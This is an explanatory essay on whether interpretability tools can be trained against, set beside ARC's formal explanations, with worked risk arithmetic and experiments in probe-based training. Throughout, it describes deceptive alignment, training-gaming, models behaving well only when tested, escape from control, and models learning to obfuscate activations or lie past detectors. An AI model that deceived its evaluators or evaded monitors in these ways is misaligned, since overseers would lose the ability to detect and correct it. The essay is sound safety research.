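# Mechanistic interpretability strong enough to train against, compared with ARC's approach

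## The problem both programmes try to solve

A neural network is a program made by an automatic procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the program does its task well. The people who run the procedure end up with a program that works but that they cannot explain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output. Ambitious mechanistic interpretability aims at a full and faithful account of those steps, while more modest work aims at useful partial insight. With a good enough account, developers could penalise a model during training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. The output of the interpretability tool would then become part of what training optimises, which researchers call training against the tool.

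The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has a related goal but a different method. It works on formal explanations of networks that algorithms would use and no person would need to read. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned to run it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing the move, he sorted most current alignment research into three kinds: work on how a model's training carries over to new situations, on stopping a misbehaving model from doing damage, and on detecting misbehaviour. In a footnote, he named the largest exception he could think of, ambitious mechanistic interpretability, "especially solutions intended to be strong enough that you could train against them". He called that work quite similar to ARC's and wanted it analysed in the same way, but he thought that "ARC's approach is significantly more likely to pan out".

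He gave no argument for the comparison there. In a reply to a reader below the post, he called his view "biased" and said both programmes were extremely hard. Assessing the claim requires knowing how developers train networks and what that training leaves undetermined.

### How training works

The numbers that make up a network are its weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network influences another, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training changes the weights, but they usually stay fixed afterwards, so everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same ones.

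Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes in turning a particular input into an output. A question about chess and a question about tax law run through the same weights but produce different activations. If a model has anything like a belief about the question it is given, the activations are the natural place to look for it.

A loss is a formula that measures a model's performance as a single number, where lower is better. In the first stage of training a language model, the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that came next. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a person or a program scores the attempt. This score, called the reward, serves the same purpose as a loss, except that higher is better.

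Gradient descent tunes the weights. For each weight, it computes how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, L(θ) is the average loss over the training inputs, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight. Developers choose the loss and the data, and gradient descent finds some set of weights with a low loss, so nobody chooses the algorithm that those weights carry out.

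### Why good behaviour in training settles so little

A behavioural loss is an average over the inputs a model receives. Each term depends only on the input x and the model's output f(x), not on the computation that produced f(x).

Suppose network A always answers honestly, while network B answers honestly whenever its activations carry signs of a test and otherwise says whatever serves some other goal. If every training input produces these signs, A and B give the same outputs throughout training, so their losses are equal. If neither loss can fall any further, the gradient is zero for both, and gradient descent changes neither network. The loss gives the developer no reason to prefer one to the other.

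Adding more training inputs is only a partial solution. Developers can stage a situation in which a model seems to be unwatched and penalise bad behaviour there, but they cannot stage every situation that matters. A chance to seize control of a company's computers, for example, is hard to fake convincingly if the model is good at spotting fakes.

Alignment researchers worry about two ways of ending up with something like B. Training-gaming means pursuing whatever behaviour training is likely to reinforce. Deceptive alignment means good behaviour by a model in training because it pursues other goals and expects good behaviour to serve them. A deceptively aligned model games its training for the sake of something further, whereas a training-gamer need not have any further aim. (Talk of a model's "goals" is shorthand for a stable tendency to produce outputs that bring about a certain result.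 It implies nothing about experience.)

Christiano describes training-gaming roughly as follows. A developer catches a model cheating on its tasks, builds environments that penalise the cheating, and trains until the cheating stops. The model may have lost the tendency to cheat, or it may have kept it and become more careful to avoid penalties. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this second outcome look more likely than it did before. If such a model were powerful enough, it might eventually escape human control, because escaping is another way to cheat without being penalised. Its developer would try to notice the escape, regain control and retrain, but the retraining would favour models that keep anyone from noticing.

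Deceptive alignment would be harder to catch, since the model might look better than an honest one. Christiano thinks current systems already know when someone is evaluating them. A model that needed to be deployed as widely as possible to achieve its goal would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. If gradient descent drifted towards such long-term goals, training would reinforce the drift, and further training might make the model cleverer without correcting the goals. He thinks the training data make this drift more likely because they contain many agents who pursue ambitious long-term goals. He also applies the argument to "grad student descent", his phrase for researchers who keep adjusting their methods until something seems to work better, because they too select for what looks good.

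The argument about A and B shows that a behavioural loss cannot distinguish them, but not that gradient descent tends to find B. Which network it finds depends on the architecture, the order of the data, the starting weights and many other factors, and developers can adjust these. Christiano considers research on such adjustments a promising set of bets, but he worries that the bets are correlated, because they would all fail if very capable models became training-gamers however they were trained. He still thinks it more likely than not that existing methods could in principle last until AI is broadly superhuman, in the modest sense that developers can get competitive work out of a system without it taking over.

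Researchers disagree about how well aligned current AI is. Christiano writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for Anthropic staff, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. A more pessimistic commenter on Christiano's post doubted that any technique now used on deployed models has a chance of scaling much further, and described most of what developers call alignment as more reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely connected to good behaviour.

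Better measurement might settle some of this, but most of the measurements are of behaviour, so they have the same problem as the loss. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra wrote that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

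### Changing what the loss depends on

If a behavioural loss gives A and B the same score, one remedy is to add a term that can differ between them. Both programmes aim to supply one. In ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the term would come from a tool that examines the network's computation, while ARC would use a mathematical estimate, deduced from the weights, of what the network would do in situations that nobody can stage.

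A reader thought ARC's work was just another attempt to shape how models generalise, and Christiano replied by contrasting it with ordinary practice. Developers ordinarily optimise performance on the training distribution (the range of inputs that training covers), then adjust the architecture or the curriculum and hope the model behaves well on other inputs. ARC wants to define a loss that captures performance on those other inputs, and optimise that. Christiano expects ARC's methods to work even if competitive reinforcement learning reliably produces training-gamers, whereas the usual approaches work only if some practical change to training prevents this.

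An interpretability tool that is good enough for inspecting a finished model may be inadequate as a training signal, which is why Christiano, in a footnote, singles out solutions strong enough to train against. One obvious way to use interpretability to make a model honest is to find the pattern of activations that corresponds to dishonesty and penalise the model whenever it appears. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this the dumbest possible strategy of its kind and explains how it goes wrong. The model can rotate or disperse the concept, so that the same information sits in a different pattern of activations and the model avoids the penalty while remaining dishonest.

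The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in the problem partly because of its research method. It counts an algorithm as unsatisfactory if its researchers can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down. This lets them reject most ideas on paper, though they concede that they may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Behavioural training fails the test because deceptive alignment is a plausible way for it to break down, even if that never happens.

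Christiano founded ARC in 2021. According to METR's profile page *Paul Christiano*, he had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and led the research behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. That paper helped establish the practice of training models on people's judgements of their behaviour, a method whose limits ARC now wants to get around. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit by someone who had known ARC by reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract, and to whom mechanistic interpretability had seemed more concrete and approachable.

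The two fields are nonetheless closely related. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification (Alignment Research Center). The fields differ most clearly in what each would give a user. A reader asked Christiano what it would mean to explain a chess-playing network, since traditional interpretability would aim for a chess algorithm that people can read. He replied that ARC's explanation should let a computer estimate how often the network wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out a large number of games, but that it would not teach anyone chess. If the network stopped playing well in certain situations, the estimate for those situations should fall, although the word "trying" would not appear in any output.

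### A present-day case

ARC used to include a second group, ARC Evals, which tested what advanced models can do. The group announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC (METR, *Updates*), and it took the name METR that December. METR is now a separate non-profit that evaluates models and reviews AI companies' claims about risk. Christiano is no longer affiliated with it, and it does not work on ARC's explanations.

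One of METR's reviews bears directly on the difference between A and B. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers its models pose. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day. The *Risk Report* argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to misbehave unnoticed, and that severe and pervasive misalignment of which the company is unaware is very unlikely. It lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

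In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they affirmed the risk was low but questioned the report's methodology.

The review has limits. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR states that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. The review is still an outside judgement on one of the leading developers, but its reassurance may not last. Anthropic's case rests partly on the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, and the company acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If later models acquire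 strong covert capabilities, a developer who wants to say that a model is safe will need a reason to think that it is A rather than B.

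## What "strong enough to train against" means

Suppose a developer has a tool that reads a network's activations and returns a score, which is high when the network looks dishonest. Network A, which is honest, gets a low score, and network B, which is honest only when tested, gets a high one. The developer can use the score to reject B or to guide training. The more closely the score guides the search for weights, the more likely the search is to find a third network, B′, which behaves like B but scores like A. A tool is strong enough to train against if training on its score leads to A and not to B′.

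Hubinger (2022) called this property robust-to-training transparency in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. In his example, the tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer adds a loss term that penalizes that reading. If the tools are robust to training, they will not show that the model has stopped caring about gold coins when it still does.

Many people doubt that any current tool qualifies. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz told developers to train only on a model's final output, never on the method behind it or on a technique for analysing that method. He argued that developers need the technique to find out when the model misbehaves.

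### From a final test to a term in the loss

Developers can use an internal score without training on it. In the mildest case, they train the network without the tool, then run the tool once on the trained network to decide whether to deploy it. Gradient descent can't have adapted the network to the tool, because the weights would be the same if the tool didn't exist.

Choosing among several finished networks adds a little selection pressure. If a developer trains eight networks and deploys the one with the lowest score, the choice carries at most three bits of information (log₂ 8). The developer can end up deploying a network that evades the tool only if one of the eight already evaded it by chance.

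Researchers can also use the score for hill-climbing, which means trying a new dataset or curriculum, scoring the resulting model and keeping the changes that help. This is Christiano's "grad student descent" with an internal score in place of a behavioural one. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, compares it to the ordinary use of validation data, which developers hold back from training so that they can compare versions of a model. People overfit to validation data, but much less than gradient descent overfits to training data. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, presents hill-climbing as a large part of the value of a lie detector. With a reliable detector, researchers would no longer have only one attempt at alignment, and it would become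 more like normal experimental work, in which they find failures and fix them.

In filtering, the tool scores each of the model's answers during training, and the developer drops the flagged ones before the model learns from them. No gradient pushes the score down, but the bad answers that remain are the ones the tool missed, and over millions of examples the model learns from those. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of such options, leaves open whether filtering is better or worse than a penalty. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.)

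In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a multiple of the score s from the reward, so that R = R_task − λs, where λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. The usual algorithms then make high-reward attempts more probable. Their gradient is an average of R·∇log p(y), where y is the text the model produced and p(y) is the probability the model gave it. The score affects this gradient only through R, so the slope of s does not appear. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) recounts a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues and calls the resulting pressure indirect. The penalty makes attempts that trigger the tool rarer, but the gradient has no term that favors producing the same text with different activations. Indirect pressure can still do harm, because if the system happens to find a way to deceive without triggering the tool, reinforcement learning will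 make it more frequent, as Byrnes (2026) notes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

The most direct use puts the score in the loss:

L = L_task + λ·s

The tool's score s depends on the activations a, which depend on the weights θ, so the chain rule gives ∂s/∂θ = (∂s/∂a)(∂a/∂θ). Training against the tool therefore gives gradient descent the gradient of s, as well as that of the task loss, at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, the gradient of s contains a trillion numbers per step, while choosing among eight finished networks provides three bits in total. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes these gradients as strong signals about how to break the tool.

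The order of these last two uses is partly guesswork. Nanda writes that he does not know how much harder it is for a model to defeat a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from the activations) without gradients through it. A commenter on his post guessed that reinforcement learning might be worse than training with those gradients, because gradients through one probe would mostly teach the model to defeat that probe, while what it learned from the reward might defeat many.

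### Two ways to lower the score

Training can lower s by removing the bad property, which turns B into A. It can also lower s by obfuscation, a change in the internals that improves the score while the property remains, which turns B into B′. The developer sees the same low score in both cases. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 summary of this worry: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

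If A and B′ do equally well on the training tasks, L_task is the same for both. Since s is also the same, so is the total loss. The developer then has the same problem as with A and B under a purely behavioural loss.

Often, though, the task loss favours either removing the tendency to cheat or hiding it. If cheating earns a better result on the task, removing the tendency raises L_task, while hiding it may not. If hiding it would disrupt computations the model needs for the task, removal may raise L_task less. As a rough guide, training favours removal when obfuscation would raise L_task more than removal would, but gradient descent moves in small steps and can miss a lower-loss solution that is far away.

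Nanda similarly says that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If the model can do the task well only by defeating the tool, the tool has to be very robust. If the model can also do the task well honestly, defeating the tool only has to be harder than learning the honest way, a much easier requirement to meet. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to...* (2026) adds that the strength of the pressure towards the bad behaviour matters too. A model that avoids shutdown because survival serves nearly all of its goals is a poor candidate for training against a simple probe. A better candidate is a cheating habit that the model could easily do without, caught early by a method that captures the deep structure of the model's thinking.

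Kaufmann and colleagues have tried to make such judgements about chains of thought before training begins. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that they divide the reward into a part that depends on the reasoning and a part that depends on the output, then classify the two parts as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They expect the reasoning to become harder to monitor only when the two parts conflict.

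### A worked example

Suppose 20% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and a detector flags 90% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 produce misaligned models, of which the detector flags 180 and misses 20. The other 800 produce aligned models, of which it flags 40 and passes 760.

A developer who uses the detector as a final test discards each flagged model and starts a fresh run until a model passes. That model is in effect a random draw from the 780 that would pass, so the chance that it is misaligned is 20/780, or 2.6%. Each run passes with probability 0.78, so the developer needs 1/0.78 = 1.28 runs on average.

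Another developer keeps the flagged models and trains them against the detector until they pass. Suppose this training repairs half of the 180 flagged misaligned models, teaches the other half to pass while still misaligned, and does no harm to the 40 flagged aligned models. That leaves 90 misaligned models, plus the 20 that the detector missed originally, so the risk that a model is misaligned is 110 in 1,000, or 11%. Every model now passes, so the detector flags none of those 110.

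More generally, let p be the share of runs that give a misaligned model, d the share of misaligned models that the detector flags, f the share of aligned models that it flags, and r the share of flagged misaligned models that training really repairs. The remaining risk is then

- after testing: p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
- after training: p(1 − dr)

With the numbers above, the two approaches carry equal risk when r is about 0.97. Repairing 90% of the flagged misaligned models leaves a risk of 3.8%. Repairing all of them leaves 2%, slightly better than testing, because each rerun in testing is another chance to produce a misaligned model that the detector misses.

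A more accurate detector does not close the gap between testing and training. If it flagged 99% of misaligned models, the risk after testing would fall to about 0.3%. If training repaired half of those flagged, the risk after training would fall only from 11% to 10%. Training would have to repair 99.7% of them to bring the risk as low as testing does. A detector that is excellent for testing can therefore be poor for training, because the result of training depends on r, and nobody can learn r by checking the detector on models that have never trained against it.

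In MacDermott's own, more pessimistic example, only 10% of his training ideas give an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail it. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails is close in weight space to a model that passes. Discarding the models that fail raises the chance of alignment to 50%, while adding a penalty for failing to the loss probably leaves it at 10%. He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster with the phrase and the prize on it, so the first passer-by looks up the translation, whether or not they know any French.

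He concludes that training against a misalignment detector is doomed and that validating with one is a good idea. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, rejects this as a general rule. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test times the ratio of the pass rates for aligned and misaligned models. In the example with 1,000 runs, that is 4:1 times 0.95/0.10, or 38:1. Training on the signal could make the test worthless, reducing the ratio to 1, but it could also improve the odds before the test. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are not yet fixed. If training raised those odds above 38:1, the developer would be better off than with validation alone, even if the test became worthless.

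That is a real possibility, but it needs an argument that the signal improves the odds so much. The default should be to test.

The case for testing depends mainly on reruns being independent. In practice, successive runs share most of their code, data and people. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the developer's whole method is bad, in which case every run gives a misaligned model, and that otherwise every run gives an aligned one. Rerunning until something passes then leaves the risk at 20%, because even a bad method produces a pass about once in ten tries. But after one flag, the chance that the method is bad is 82%, and after two it is 99%, so the developer should change the method instead of trying again. The reply to MacDermott recommends roughly this approach, using a good detector on runs you can throw away and learning from it which ideas to drop.

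The example also assumes that the developer knows the detector's error rates and can afford to discard models. In the reply's scenario, each final run costs $10 billion, and an organisation might throw away several before it lost patience. The starting odds could also be much worse. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of models are aligned, and these are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, testing raises the chance of alignment to only 2%.

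### What a tool would need

A tool is therefore worth training against only if it makes r very high, which places several requirements on the tool and one on the developer.

Interpretability strong enough to train against needs faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the network performs. For example, a probe for dishonesty might respond to hesitant phrasing instead, because the lies in its training examples happened to be hesitant. The probe might work well on a finished model, but if a model were trained against it, gradient descent could remove the hesitancy and leave the lying.

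Interpretability strong enough to train against also needs to cover every part of the network where the bad property could occur. Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, where researchers pick a part of a model and understand it, from worst-case transparency, where they can answer questions about the whole model, such as whether a certain kind of reasoning exists anywhere in it. Alignment mostly depends on worst-case transparency, because a model can be unsafe even if the part researchers understand is safe.

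Hubinger also thinks a deceptive model would defeat such tools more easily than gradient descent would, since gradient descent is a simple process of small local steps. The model could plan around tools it knew little about, for example by committing to act aligned until something very strange happened. He admits that gradient descent has some advantages, because it acts directly on the model's internals and training uses far more computing power than running the model. One way to require less of the tools is to look for a precursor of deception, such as planning far ahead, and train that away before deception can start. This works only if the model cannot become deceptive without the precursor.

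The tool must stay valid while the weights change. A developer who calibrates it at the start of training will soon be applying it to a different network. The developer could refit the tool during training, but Nanda worries more about this than about using a fixed probe. After training against a fixed probe, the developer can probably train a new one. If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, training pushes against every version in turn, and the model may end up with representations that no probe can read. Hubinger would prefer to understand each change as gradient descent makes it, so that researchers can see whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool. ARC also plans to monitor training, to detect structure as the model acquires it.

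Byrnes suggests another way to protect the tool, based on a theory of the human brain. In this theory, beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain and learn from different signals. A person's belief that a friend is suffering can trigger an innate reward signal, which changes what the person wants but does not directly change the belief. The reward signal therefore does not corrupt the reading of the belief that triggered it. Language models have no such division, so a commenter suggested updating only the weights responsible for desires, but admitted that such weights may not exist.

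The time, computation and engineering work a tool requires limit what a developer can do. Byrnes points out that in principle the tool could be a team of researchers who stop the model after every computation, study its activations for a week and give it a score for scheming, but training would then never finish. A probe takes very little computation, but Nanda expects that changing the highly optimised training software of a leading company would be a "massive pain". A commenter disagreed and estimated that the work would take a few days. A faithful account of a whole network would take far more computation than a probe, and a developer would compare that with the 1.28 runs that testing needs in the example.

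Finally, the developer has to keep a second check out of training, one whose errors do not follow the first one's, because a low score is weak evidence that a model is aligned once training has used that score. In the example, suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first, and training against the first has not weakened the second. The second detector would flag 99 of the 110 misaligned models that remain, and the risk in a model that passes would fall from 11% to 1.3%. If the developer used both detectors only as tests, and their errors were independent, the risk would be lower still, at about 0.3%.

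Researchers disagree about whether any such check survives. Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's post, said the main argument against training on internals is the need for a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing deeper to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, and that if training breaks a linear probe, more complex probes or a probe for another concept may still work. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) tries three ways to keep detection working: training against several probes together, keeping some probes out of training, and fitting new ones afterwards. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* argues that the actual red line is leaving no uncorrelated measure for validation. That seems a better rule than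 a ban on all uses of internals, but correlation between tools is hard to measure, and a developer who misjudges it may never find out.

### Why full understanding might do better

A linear probe reads only one direction in the activations, whereas a full account of the network would follow the whole path from input to output. If training moved the signs of dishonesty to another direction, the information would still have to reach the output to affect behaviour. An account that missed the new route would no longer match what the network does, and developers could treat that mismatch as a warning of obfuscation.

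However, the gap might be hard to find. B′ is honest on every training input, so the mechanism that makes it dishonest elsewhere may not affect any output the developer can check. A full account would have to explain what the weights would do on inputs nobody has tried.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued that obfuscation limits how useful less ambitious methods can be. These methods find a signal and optimise against it, which creates an incentive to obfuscate. Developers can slow this process, for example by hill-climbing instead of training. The commenter thought full understanding might have a much higher limit, because developers could see what had gone wrong and correct it at the root, and because it might also hold up better under the same amount of optimisation.

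If developers could correct the underlying causes of problems, they might not need to train against a tool. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes John Wentworth's proposal to write an alignment target directly into a model's internals. It also quotes the writer williawa, who thinks this is much harder than finding a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. Williawa therefore expects that attempts to change a model's internals will probably involve training.

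Another commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post doubted that people can fully understand AI systems, since the systems take on more of the world's detail than a person can hold. In the commenter's view, answering one question at a time does not help, because being certain of one answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that would overturn it. The commenter had once been more hopeful about good heuristic arguments that fall short of proof, but became less so partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. Byrnes agrees that training against interpretability would be safe if the tools could detect every problematic thought, but he thinks such tools are unlikely.

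## Experiments that used internal signals in training

Nobody can tell in advance whether training against a tool will repair a model or only teach it to pass the tool's check, so several groups have tried it on language models with between one and fourteen billion weights. Each experiment needs some way to judge the model's behaviour other than the tool's score. Some probes read the activations of the model being trained, while others read those of a separate copy that never changes, and this difference also matters.

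### A lie detector among the labellers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to help label training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. They fitted the probe on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used it as a lie detector on the rest.

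Cundy and Gleave assumed that labellers prefer a lie unless the detector warns them about it. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Between answers with rewards R₁ and R₂, a labeller picks the first with probability exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)], so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, a detected lie beats the truth 12% of the time, though they put that figure at about 5%. They acknowledge that the detector does not remove the incentive to lie, since the best strategy is still to tell lies that it misses.

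Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it did not write, here the fixed pairs in the dataset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy. The model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. To test whether the models had become honest, Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o judge the models' answers to held-out questions from the dataset. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

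With GRPO, how often the models lied after training depended strongly on the share of lies the detector caught. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers and almost always got past the detector. When it caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of its answers. DPO was much less sensitive to the detector's accuracy, and a model trained using DPO with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers.

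The rewards help to explain the difference. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately gets an average reward of 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d per lie, which is more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if d is below a third. Against a detector that catches 60% of lies, the average is 0.2. The GRPO models that lied against such detectors must therefore have found lies that the detector misses unusually often. Such lies are easier to find in on-policy training, where the model tries many answers and learns which score well, than under DPO, where it doesn't try any.

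Even an accurate detector may only delay the point at which training starts to favour lying. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026 that favours rewarding models with probe readings, argues that an accurate probe is fairly safe in reinforcement learning because nearly all the attempts that pass are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, that is true only at first. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts, 20 of them lies, and the detector catches 18 of the lies. The average reward is 0.15. Truthful answers score 0.85 above the average and the two undetected lies 1.85 above it, so training reinforces both, while the detected lies die out. Among the 22 attempts that remain, the average is 1.09. Truthful answers now score slightly below average and the undetected lies 0.91 above it, so training starts to favour lying.

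But GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had seen too few successful lies to learn to reward them. With a more powerful reward model, deception generally rose at the same detector accuracy. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn this, so the 90% threshold may not hold for them.

A penalty for drifting from the original model helped too. GRPO subtracts β times the KL divergence from its training objective, where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β rose, while for β below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and no significant difference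 under DPO. The penalty works by keeping the model close to an honest starting point, so it is of little use to a developer who doubts that the starting point is honest. Cundy and Gleave note that developers now train reasoning models with lower and lower values of β.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried a task in which the model had less to gain from fooling the probe. In *Features as Rewards*, they aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with confidence. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the team fitted probes to predict those marks from Gemma's activations.

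One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates how likely each is to be false. If the estimate is high, Gemma gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is the relevant grade multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic.

The main result was a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this was for the whole system, and much of it depended on the monitor. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model writing on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which seems to make the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 points came from the hallucinations that the retractions and corrections resolved. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31%, and the untrained model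 achieved about the same reduction with the monitor and the insertions.

Gemini also counted the hallucinations at the end, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. A systematic error by Gemini could have affected both the labels and the final counts, although Prasad and colleagues audited many of its verdicts by hand. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced hallucinations simply by being vaguer. Gemini judged the trained model's answers better than the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, and the two models' scores on standard benchmarks were similar.

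Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000 by a conservative estimate.

The two probes that supplied the reward read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. They never read the trained model itself. Cundy and Gleave's detector likewise read only the original model's activations. A frozen network always produces the same activations for the same text, so in both cases the score depends on the text alone. Such a score is a behavioural loss, and it cannot distinguish network A, which is honest, from network B, which is honest only when tested.

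An advantage of using a frozen copy is that the trained model can improve its score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. That may be why the probes still worked afterwards. When Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, the success rate of its corrections and retractions hardly changed, though they tried this with only one random seed. Goodfire reports in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on its research programme, that the method kept working through billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reinforcement learning.

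### Probes that read the model in training

Developers have to read a model's activations to penalise it for how it computes an answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests the most direct method, which passes the gradient through the probe into the model's weights. The researchers trained only on the probe's signal and a penalty for drift. They used this method to reduce compliance with harmful requests in Mistral 7B and in a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed, and to reduce lying in Qwen3-14B.

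The model writes an answer, and the probe computes a score z for each token from the activations. A positive z indicates harm or dishonesty. The loss for that token is max(0, 1 + z), which is zero when z is −1 or lower. A KL term penalises changes in how the model responds to ordinary instructions.

The researchers first trained the models against a frozen probe. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests, averaging above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. In general, developers can train a model until monitors on its activations stop firing, even though the behaviour being monitored continues.

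They then refitted the probe after each update to the model, using the same labelled examples but the model's new activations. This time harmful compliance fell substantially, and Qwen's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

The researchers measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its stated beliefs. Another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, graded the answers. This sample size gives each figure a standard error of about five percentage points, so the overall rise is clear but small differences between probes are not. The researchers also used these prompts to pick the best version of each model, which probably inflates the results slightly. When prompted for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original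 Qwen wrote one, while the trained model replied that the animal was real.

The harmfulness results were messier. The trained models almost never refused outright. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were empty or garbled, particularly from Mistral. The probe loss penalises activations that look harmful but does not specify a good answer, so gradient descent moved the models toward other outputs that were easy to produce.

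The same experiments support the point that a tool's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its value in training. On the original models, a single linear probe and a set of sixteen non-linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless text about equally well. When used as a training signal, the set of sixteen reduced harmfulness more than the single probe did at the same level of general ability.

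The researchers also fitted fresh linear probes to the finished models and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random bad example above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For dishonesty, the fresh probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, against 0.99 on the original model. For harmfulness, they scored 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.88 and 0.89. The probes were tested on labelled texts from a dataset, so these scores show that the models still represent the difference between honest and dishonest text. A developer would also want to know how many of the trained model's own remaining lies a fresh probe catches.

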